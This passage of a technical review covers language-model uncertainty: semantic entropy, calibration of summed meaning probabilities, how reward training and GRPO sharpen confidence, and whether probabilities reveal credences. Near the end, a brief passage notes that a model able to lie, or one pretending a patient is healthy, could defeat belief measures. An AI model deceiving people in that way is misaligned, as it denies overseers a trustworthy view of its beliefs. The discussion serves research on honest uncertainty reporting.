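Some mistakes come from the definition of sameness rather than from the entailment model. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate classes and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

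A looser rule treats two answers as the same if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. Farquhar and colleagues use it for short answers about facts in biographies. It would fix the BSkyB case, but it also matches "1998" with both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. Since the software compares a new answer with only one member of each class, the number of classes can then depend on the order of the answers.

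A stronger entailment model would reduce the first kind of error. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with people's. But in McCabe and colleagues' test, the small model did about as well as GPT-4o-mini at lower cost. No entailment model can determine whether the exact day matters, because that depends on why someone is asking.

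### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace and disagree on the profession, so it makes little sense to ask whether they mean the same thing. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not help much, because the new sentence may be about the person's family instead of their work. The entropy would then measure uncertainty about what to mention next.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore score individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and then did the following:

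1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The software computes the semantic entropy of those three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the software sets that question's entropy to its maximum.

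The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. The claim scores had a higher AUROC than either of two methods that ask GPT-4 whether a claim is true. In a different test, the system withheld the most doubtful claims and counted how many of the rest were right. One of the GPT-4 methods did slightly better on this test once the system withheld more than about a fifth of the claims.

This was a small test of a 2023 model. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since checking 150 claims requires 2,700 new answers, plus the calls needed to write the questions and compare the answers. With four answers per question, the entropy can take only five values from 0 to 2 bits, although averaging over six questions gives the final score more possible values. Farquhar and colleagues found that most errors came from the questions, which sometimes did not test the main point of the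 claim. If the claim is that someone won a prize in 1987 and the question is which country they lived in, consistent answers are not evidence that they won the prize.

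## Do probabilities summed over meanings match how often the model is right?

In the Canberra example, the probabilities of the three wordings of the right answer add up to 0.55. To check whether such totals match how often the model is right, one can collect many questions on which the model's most probable meaning has about the same total, and count how often that meaning is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for dozens of open models. The totals matched the success rates well for base models that answered briefly, but often badly for post-trained models and for models that reasoned before answering.

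### Calibration over meaning classes

Nakkiran and colleagues call the rule that sorts answers into meaning classes a collapsing function, B. It takes a question and an answer and returns a class, whose probability is again the sum of its answers' probabilities. The semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class, which is 0.55 in the Canberra example. A model is calibrated with respect to B if the top class is right 55% of the time among questions with a confidence of 0.55, and likewise for every other level of confidence. The test doesn't use the 0.35 for Sydney, so it is weaker than requiring the probability of every class to be accurate.

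B can be any rule for sorting answers, such as by their first letter. A model might be calibrated for meanings but not for first letters, so the theory has to explain why it would be calibrated for meanings when pretraining scores only tokens.

### Why training on tokens might calibrate meanings

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the top class by 0.64, then rescaling all the answers' probabilities to sum to one, lowers the confidence to 0.6. This easy correction reduces the model's average log loss on these questions from 0.696 to 0.673 nats, not counting the loss from the choice of wording, which stays the same.

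Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B if and only if no reweighting of this kind, even by a factor that depends on the confidence, would lower its loss on the test questions. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small possible gain corresponds to a small calibration error. The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the error. Correcting the 10-point error above saves 0.023 nats per question, but correcting a 2-point error would save less than 0.001, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove the last few points.

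Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining leaves no reduction in loss that the model could easily have learned. A theorem gives this some support. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of reweightings, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves almost nothing to gain from those reweightings. Nobody has proved the assumption for real language models, but it is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one. It may also explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident. Their developers care about accuracy, so they often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise, while developers of language models closely watch the loss on new text.

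What remains is whether the reweighting is easy to learn. A language model can't change the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues derive what it would have to do at each token:

new p(token) ∝ p(token) × [1 + (f − 1) × g]

Here f is the factor for the top class, such as 0.64, and g is the probability that an answer continuing from this token will fall in that class. In the Canberra example, the first token "Sydney" has g = 0, so its weight is unchanged, while "Canberra" has g = 1, so its weight is multiplied by 0.64. The token "The" can lead to "The capital is Canberra", with probability 0.10, or "The capital is Melbourne", with probability 0.02, so its g is 0.83 and its weight is multiplied by 0.70.

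The model must therefore be able to compute g before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if it can, a small circuit can compute the new token probabilities from the old ones. This means a model could represent the correction, but they don't prove that training finds it, so this step is also partly conjecture.

The theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, from the question alone, how often its answers will express each meaning. The model doesn't have to identify the right meaning, so one can check this condition without an answer key.

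### What the experiments found

The tests covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the mostly competition-level problems from OpenMathInstruct-2. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. They extracted most mathematical answers by matching text, and used Qwen3-14B to shorten and group the others.

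Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This table shows a smoothed version of the expected calibration error (ECE) for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, one word | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
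| Post-trained, one word | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors of about 0.95 look suspicious. They are possible only if the model gives nearly the same answer every time and is wrong on about 95% of the questions, which is very poor for these models. A formatting problem may account for part of the error, because Qwen models sometimes started reasoning when the prompt asked for one word, and the researchers discarded replies that were too long.

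The good result for full sentences matters most for paraphrase splitting. The worked examples deliberately varied their sentence structure, which encouraged the models to spread each answer over many wordings, but the summed probabilities stayed accurate. Calibration was also unrelated to how capable a base model was, and even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had found that larger models were better calibrated.

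These results hold for untruncated sampling at temperature 1. If a question has two possible answers with one wording each, and the model gives the more likely answer a probability of 0.70, sampling at temperature 0.5 would raise that to 0.84 and make a calibrated model look overconfident.

To test the theory more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons (LoRA adapters) for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict, from a GSM8K question and without any reasoning, the distribution of final answers that the original model would give. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also better calibrated. However, the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one dataset. In most of the hard-to-predict cases, the model reasoned step by step, so the correlation could partly reflect some other effect of reasoning.

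The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions make the training text a poor guide to the truth, but they did not test this.

### Why reasoning breaks the match

Before working through a hard problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer. It therefore can't make the easy correction of adjusting its first tokens to make that answer more or less likely.

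Surprisingly, the base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Suppose that 30 of 50 solutions to a problem reach the right number and the other 20 each reach a different wrong number. The confidence is only 0.6, but the most common answer is right. This was the usual pattern on GSM8K, so the most common answer was almost always right, although it often had a weak plurality. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. An answer reached by 60% of the sampled solutions can therefore be right more than 60% of the time on easy problems and less than 60% of the time on hard ones.

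### Why rewards sharpen the distribution

Researchers have known since at least 2022 that training on human preferences can harm calibration on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 plots made the effect famous a year later. Nakkiran and colleagues found it for open-ended answers too. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example responses, and one also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. DPO is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense, and in their ICLR 2026 abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the harm to "instruction-tuning procedures" more generally.

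A small calculation shows why the two kinds of training differ. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, where the likelier of two answers is right 60% of the time. If the model gives that answer with probability q, its average reward for correctness is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

The expected reward is 0.52 at q = 0.6 and rises to 0.60 at q = 1, so always giving the more likely answer maximises it, as with Wagner and Abend's coin. The log loss, by contrast, is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67 nats, and reaches 1.85 nats at q = 0.99.

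In practice, a penalty for moving away from the starting model may keep q below 1. For example, using the formula from the start of this report with β = 0.05, a model that starts at q = 0.6 would end up at 0.99.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue more generally that without a term that rewards variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their argument doesn't establish this when several responses are correct, because any mixture of them earns the same reward. A mixture earns less on average when the model is uncertain which answer is correct. Their experiment does show probability becoming more concentrated. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence,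 computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a version of the ECE that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes, and their reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. With this reward, the methods PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated predictions, while GRPO produced highly overconfident ones. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO dividing each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

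Dividing by the standard deviation can do harm. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time and the model's predictions are all close to 0.9. Raising a prediction slightly increases the reward at a rate of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, when the event happens, and reduces it at a rate of 1/0.1, or 10, when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the two effects balance, because 0.9 × 1/0.9 equals 0.1 × 1/0.1. But the rewards also vary about nine times as much within a group when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The upward push comes nine times as often, so the predictions drift towards 1.

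### Comparing training methods in 2026

The recent controlled experiments are limited evidence of how much damage reward training does to models that people use now, because they use small open models and most of them measure something other than the probability of a meaning class.

Yu, Niu and colleagues ran the closest test in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). They trained three models on questions from HotpotQA, rewarding only correct answers, and measured calibration on that dataset and three others. They then tried adding a second reward, which was higher for a correct answer when more of the other seven answers in its group agreed with it, and higher for a wrong answer when more of them disagreed. If five answers wrongly say Sydney and three correctly say Canberra, each "Sydney" disagrees with three of the other seven and gets 0.43. A wrong answer that nobody else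 gave would get 1. The table shows the average ECE over the four datasets.

| Model family | Before this training | Reward for correctness | With the agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Rewarding correctness alone barely changed the average error. For Llama, the error fell on HotpotQA but rose from 0.119 to 0.169 on another dataset, NQ-Open. One likely reason is that the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have done much of the damage before the experiment began. The agreement reward reduced the error a lot, but it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where Llama scored 27.0% instead of 30.8%.

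However, Yu and colleagues measure confidence as exp(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy in nats, and this is not ideal. In the Canberra example it gives 0.37, although the top class has a probability of 0.55. A model with perfectly calibrated class probabilities could therefore have a sizeable error on this test.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared training methods on identical data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. It measured confidence by the probability of a label, or of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. The average ECE over seven tasks was 0.163 at the start. It fell to 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses with the same loss as pretraining, but only to 0.135 after GRPO and 0.117 after DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute these last two drops to better accuracy. The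 experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can correct much of a model's miscalibration, at least on the tasks it covers, since the training data came from the same seven tasks. It doesn't show that training on rewards ruins a well-calibrated model, because this model was badly calibrated to begin with.

Xie and colleagues also show the practical effect of a sharpened distribution by letting the model look up documents whenever its confidence on a TriviaQA question was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a look-up only from 25% to 31% for the original model, because few of its confidences fell between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%.

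For models that reason, the effect of training depends on when one measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. Their confidence score measures how peaked the next-token distribution is, so it can rank problems and solutions but cannot measure calibration error. The table shows how well the score before any reasoning predicted whether the model would solve a problem, and how accuracy changed when only the most confident tenth of the finished solutions voted on the answer.

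| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, top tenth votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

(In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities on them.)

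After reinforcement learning, the score before reasoning was worse than guessing, because the model assigned its first token a higher probability on problems it went on to fail. But the same model's confidence over a finished solution was the most useful of all. As in the Gemma experiment with forced first tokens, certainty about the first token is poor evidence of whether the solution will be correct.

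### Many questions and a single one

Even perfect calibration doesn't determine how confident a model should be on any one question. Suppose two models give the same answers to 100 questions about capital cities. They get 45 right out of the 50 questions where the capital is also the country's largest city, and 25 right out of the other 50, which include the question about Australia.

| Model (invented example) | Confidence, capital is largest city | Confidence, capital is not largest city | ECE | Average log loss |
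|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.61 nats |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 nats |

(The log loss treats each question as a choice between two answers.)

Model A is right on 70 of the 100 questions where it gives its answer a probability of 0.7. Model B is right on 90% of the questions where it gives its answer 0.9, and on half of those where it gives 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet Model A gives a probability of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and Model B gives 0.5.

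Requiring calibration within each kind of question, a condition known as multicalibration, could rule out model A. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models should meet this condition for groups of questions that the models can easily tell apart, such as trivia and mathematics. But the question about Australia also belongs to the groups of questions about islands, former British colonies and planned cities, and the models' success rate may differ between these groups. Model B's lower log loss doesn't make 0.5 the correct number either, because a model that gave Canberra a probability of 1 would have an even lower loss.

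## Is a corrected probability what the model believes?

Removing every distortion in the Canberra example would mean turning truncation off, reading the full vocabulary, and adding up the probabilities of every tokenization and wording. Canberra would then get a probability of 0.55. Would that be the model's credence, its degree of belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia?

Whether a corrected probability is what the model believes depends partly on what a credence, or degree of belief, is. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish the mentalist view, that credences are real mental states that combine with desires to cause behaviour, from the behaviourist view, that they are a way of summarizing choices, so anyone whose choices are consistent enough has them. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's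 confidence usually mean the mentalist kind, because they want to explain how the model works and train it to report its confidence honestly. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual measurements would detect a model's credences if it had any.

### From "yes" to a credence

Inferring a model's credences from its output probabilities requires a rule connecting the two, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They examine three, all of which use yes-or-no questions. The table gives invented probabilities for a model's replies to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?"

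| Reply (invented example) | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.42 |
| "Correct", "It is" and other affirmations | 0.12 |
| "No" and other denials | 0.18 |
| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.42 here. This is too low because it leaves out the other ways of agreeing. The additive principle sums the probabilities of all the affirmations and gives 0.54. But the denials total only 0.18, so the model's credences in the claim and its opposite would add up to 0.72 instead of 1, with the remaining 0.28 going to replies that neither affirm nor deny. The normalised principle corrects for this by dividing the total for affirmations by the total for affirmations and denials, which gives 0.54/0.72, or 0.75.

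Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend essentially the normalised rule. They start from the summed probability of every way of assenting to a proposition, A, and compare it with the summed probability of every way of dissenting, D:

credence = A / (A + D)

The division allows for the possibility that a model will answer that, as an AI, it cannot address the question. Without the division, such a model would have a low credence in both the proposition and its opposite.

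Keeling and Street reject the ratio because it leaves out replies like "Probably". If "Yes" counts because of what it means, "Probably" and "I'm not sure" should count too, since they also express an attitude to the claim. But there is no obvious way to include them. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "Probably" 0.12, the 0.12 is the probability of that reply, not the degree of confidence that "Probably" expresses.

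Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies. They want to be able to criticize a model for writing "I am certain" when its credence is low, which requires a measure of credence that doesn't depend on the hedges. That is a good reason to want a separate measure, but it doesn't show that the ratio is the right one. Leaving out hedges matters only if they are common. In the table, their total probability is 0.20, and the credence would be 0.59 if they all counted as denials or 0.80 if they all counted as affirmations.

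Differences in how a question is worded are harder to correct for than differences in how the answer is worded. Keeling and Street point out that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" The probabilities of different wordings of an answer can be added because they are alternative outcomes of a single distribution, but two wordings of a question produce two distributions, and probability theory doesn't determine how to weight them. One could average over many wordings, but would then need a reason to think the average is the model's credence.

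### Do temperature and sampling matter?

Another way to estimate a credence is to ask the model the same question many times. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 40 answers out of 100, and Quentin Tarantino or Sofia Coppola in the rest, its estimated credence in Fincher would be about 0.40.

Keeling and Street object that the user can change this result without changing the model. If a model has credences, its weights should determine them, but the user chooses the temperature and the truncation rule. With a nucleus threshold near zero, all 100 answers would probably name the same director.

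Keeling and Street think that sampling at temperature 1 without truncation avoids the distortion from sampling settings, because it reproduces the distribution the model learned. But this only settles which distribution to use. They say we still lack an account of how a credence would reliably show up in the frequencies of a model's answers.

### Incoherent credences

The ratio that Hofweber and colleagues propose can give a model credences that contradict each other. When asked about each city separately, a model might have a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is Australia's capital and 0.45 that Sydney is, which add up to 1.2. Summing over meaning classes hides such conflicts, because the probabilities of all the answers to the open question must add up to one.

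Hofweber and colleagues don't count this against their definition. People also have incoherent credences, and coherence is a standard for judging credences rather than part of what a credence is. They justify the standard with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, so a lower score is better.

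| Credences (claim, negation) | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whichever way the facts turn out. This gives a model a reason to be coherent only if the model aims at the truth, and Hofweber and colleagues doubt that base models do.

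### Does a base model have beliefs?

A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but nothing is wrong with imagining that one is a chef when one isn't. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model's internal states resemble imagination in this respect. Pretraining selects states that help predict text, so a state that represents the world falsely isn't defective if it predicts the text better. Post-training can change this by rewarding true answers, although human raters can only reward answers they think are true.

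If this is right, base models may have no beliefs, even though their probabilities closely match how often they are right when they answer briefly. Post-trained models may have beliefs, but post-training often makes their probabilities a worse guide to accuracy.

Even a perfect base model's probabilities would mix together the beliefs of many people. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, write the probability of a text as an average over the possible belief states w of its author:

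P(text) = Σ P(w) × P(text | w), summed over every belief state w

A probability of 0.35 for "Sydney" could therefore mean that 35% of writers are certain that Sydney is the capital, even if neither the model nor any writer is 35% confident of it.

Text probabilities can still carry information about meaning. Merrill and colleagues prove that, if speakers follow certain rules, the probabilities can be used to work out which sentences entail which others. In the simplest case, each speaker repeatedly picks at random from the sentences they believe and the option of stopping. Suppose that speakers are equally likely to think that John has no cats, one cat or two, and that the only sentences are "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". Anyone who has just said "at least two" is equally likely to repeat it or to say "at least one", because they believe both. After "at least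 one", the chance of repeating it is 0.43 and the chance of "at least two" is 0.13, since some of these speakers believe that John has one cat. Because the two probabilities are equal after "at least two" but not after "at least one", we can infer that "at least two" entails "at least one" and not the reverse.

They extend the proof to more realistic speakers, who balance being informative against being brief. But the test is difficult to apply to real text. They estimate that checking four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, and that checking ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many. The proof is also about what sentences mean, and a model could represent their meanings perfectly without believing any of the sentences.

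### One coin, three distributions

Wagner and Abend argue that the search for a bridge principle has the wrong starting point, because people use language models for three different tasks: continuing text as people would write it, giving the best answer, and estimating how likely events are. In their example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, each task calls for a different distribution.

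| Task | What the model writes | Ideal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | "heads" or "tails" | How often people would write each word here, which may not be 0.60 and 0.40 |
| Give the best answer | "heads" or "tails" | 1 for "heads" |
| Estimate the chance of heads | a number | 1 for "60%" |

These differences can arise without post-training. Suppose a story includes a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the story says that someone watched the toss and always reports what she sees, a good text predictor should give a probability of 0.60 that her next word is "heads". If it says that she didn't see the toss and has to guess, the probability should be close to 1. Her guesses would match the odds only if she knew them and randomly guessed heads 60% of the time, which would make her wrong more often than always guessing heads.

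Wagner and Abend therefore think that much research on overconfidence rests on a category error. Suppose one model answers a question about someone's birth date with "March 22, 1958" and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If both have been trained to be accurate, both should give that date whenever they have no better candidate, however doubtful it is. A probability near 1 would show that the date is the model's best answer, not that the model is sure of it.

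Output probabilities can still match accuracy when continuing the text closely resembles answering correctly, as it presumably does when base models give short answers. Wagner and Abend argue against assuming that the match will hold regardless of how the model was trained or prompted.

### Why "probably heads" is hard to sort

Grouping answers by meaning works for "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but "probably heads" is a claim about the odds, which remains reasonable even if the coin lands tails. Suppose a model writes "heads" with probability 0.30, "probably heads" with 0.60 and "tails" with 0.10. Grouping "probably heads" with "heads" gives heads a probability of 0.90, while leaving it out and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.75. If "probably" means a 60% chance, counting 60% of that answer's probability as heads and the rest as tails gives 0.66.

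The extreme case is a model that always replies "probably heads". It describes the coin well every time, but sorting its replies into heads and tails would give heads a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy would be zero. The model expresses its uncertainty in the content of the reply, which the reply's probability doesn't show.

Wagner and Abend therefore prefer to ask the model for the probability outright, which they call second-order prediction. Their main argument is that the most accurate answer is then also the honest one. If a model estimates that a coin is more likely to land heads, it will be right most often by always answering "heads" when asked which side will land up. But when it is asked how likely heads is, the most accurate answer it can give is its actual estimate.

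### Tests against known odds

*Certain but not Probable?* tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten tasks with known odds, such as flipping a coin or picking a playing card. The prompts included an instruction to reply only with the result. This table shows the average probability of the models' replies when the prompt specified that the coin or die was fair, or that the choice should be random.

| Task | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
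|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.978 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Pick a month and day | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

Every reply was a possible outcome, but both models always flipped heads and always rolled a 4. When the researchers discussed such tasks with the models, both could state the correct odds. A model can give "heads" a token probability of 0.999 and also write that heads has a chance of one half, so for the coin, the token probability is clearly not a belief about the odds.

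The researchers drew only five samples per prompt in these tests, and the reported probabilities may not be the ones the sampler used. When the prompt didn't say that the die was fair, DeepSeek-Chat replied with a 4 in all five samples, although its average reported probability for that reply was 0.3. At that probability, all five samples would be 4s only about once in 400 sets. Also, "Flip a coin" asks the model to act as a random device, and no fact about the world makes "heads" the right or wrong reply. Hofweber and colleagues could fairly respond that their definition uses a different question, such as "Is it the case that the coin will land heads?"

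### Inferring a belief from many answers

If a model has a belief, that belief should affect more than one kind of answer. A doctor who thinks a patient is probably ill should also order a test and accept a bet on the result. Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for this consistency in nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

Each model received 500 cases in each of three areas. It had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, it had to give one numerical probability, two rougher judgements of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

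Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One version might be an instruction to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least 33.3%. The second might be a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, and the third a statement that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who wants the best average result should switch to yes at the same probability in all three, because 2p exceeds 1 − p when p, the chance of disease, is above one third.

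Smolin and Wilder then fitted a model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The stated probability varies randomly around z. For each decision j, the chance of a yes rises with z:

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z), with βⱼ above zero

If the model has nothing like a belief, no single hidden number z for each case should predict its answers well. Researchers tested this by estimating z from the likelihood judgements and using it to predict the decisions, and vice versa. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, where chance is 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

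For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted decisions nearly as well as all the other answers together, with over 90% of their concordance above chance. If the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would reach at least 0.86. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

This is good evidence that capable models' stated probabilities fit their decisions. Smolin and Wilder relate it to interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if attributing the belief predicts its behaviour well enough. A mentalist could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. A simple medical formula that calculates a risk score and compares it with a threshold would also pass this test, but few people would say it has beliefs.

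The experiment also doesn't show that stated probabilities are better than logprobs, because Smolin and Wilder did not measure token probabilities. All of their prompts asked for written reasoning before the stated probability. The 90% figure doesn't measure accuracy either, so a model could be consistently wrong about a patient and still score well.

### How stated probabilities can mislead

A stated probability is also text, so some of the earlier distortions affect it too. Suppose a model writes "60%" with probability 0.55 and "90%" with probability 0.45. Software that always picks the most likely token would report 60% every time, while the average over many samples would be about 73.5%. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a credence, because chance partly determines which number the model writes.

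The probability a model gives also varies with the reasoning it writes first. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per area, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. It may therefore make more sense to attribute a belief to a model together with the text in its context than to the model's weights alone.

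Stated probabilities may also fail to match the model's actions. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These models might be risk-averse, which isn't necessarily irrational, but someone who relied on their stated probabilities would predict the wrong choice. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

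A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A stated 50% can reflect good evidence that a coin is fair or no information about the question at all, and only in the second case should new evidence easily change the estimate. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that listing the possibilities with their probabilities quickly becomes impractical for long answers. They also accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite a 2023 comparison in which stated probabilities did better than estimates from logprobs. They see the poor calibration as a limitation of current models that further training can fix.

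But even well-calibrated probabilities might not reflect what the model believes. Keeling and Street quote other researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Hofweber and colleagues say that their account covers only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that can lie. Smolin and Wilder's method has the same weakness, because a model pretending that a patient was healthy could give 16 consistent answers. Detecting this would require evidence other than the model's replies.

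### Right answers inside a model that gives wrong ones

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the internal state. Researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true, and these predictions are better than chance. Keeling and Street accept that the internal states therefore contain information about truth, but not that this information must be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could use those instead. Even a belief-like state might only mark a statement as true or false, without a degree of confidence.

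Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied cases where a model gives a wrong answer although the right one can be decoded from its middle layers. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a question as a failure if the first token of the right answer did not have the highest logit, ignoring tokens such as punctuation. For each failure, they checked whether, in the middle layers, that token scored higher than up to eight decoys, which were right answers to other questions of the same kind.

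They used three methods to decode the layers. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which produces the logits, to an earlier layer. The tuned lens does the same after correcting for differences between the layers. The third is a probe trained to distinguish right answers from decoys.

| Decoding method | Failures with a decodable right answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% |
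| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |

The ranges cover the eight models. The last row is a control, and it is close to the one in nine expected from guessing between the right answer and eight decoys. The methods therefore decoded the right answer well above chance, but often on different questions. All three succeeded on only 9.8% to 16.0% of failures.

The comparison with decoys is also limited, because a decodable answer shows that the model has connected Australia with Canberra, but not that it favours Canberra over the answer it gives. The decoys for this question would be other capitals, such as Ottawa, and "Canberra" could score higher than all of them in the middle layers while "Sydney" scored higher still.

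Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final internal state to raise the right first token's support to the level typical of the model's correct answers. With this change, the token ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. This result isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the change, and failures with decodable answers were no easier to fix than similar failures without them. The complete answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of cases, because the model often continued wrongly after the right first token.

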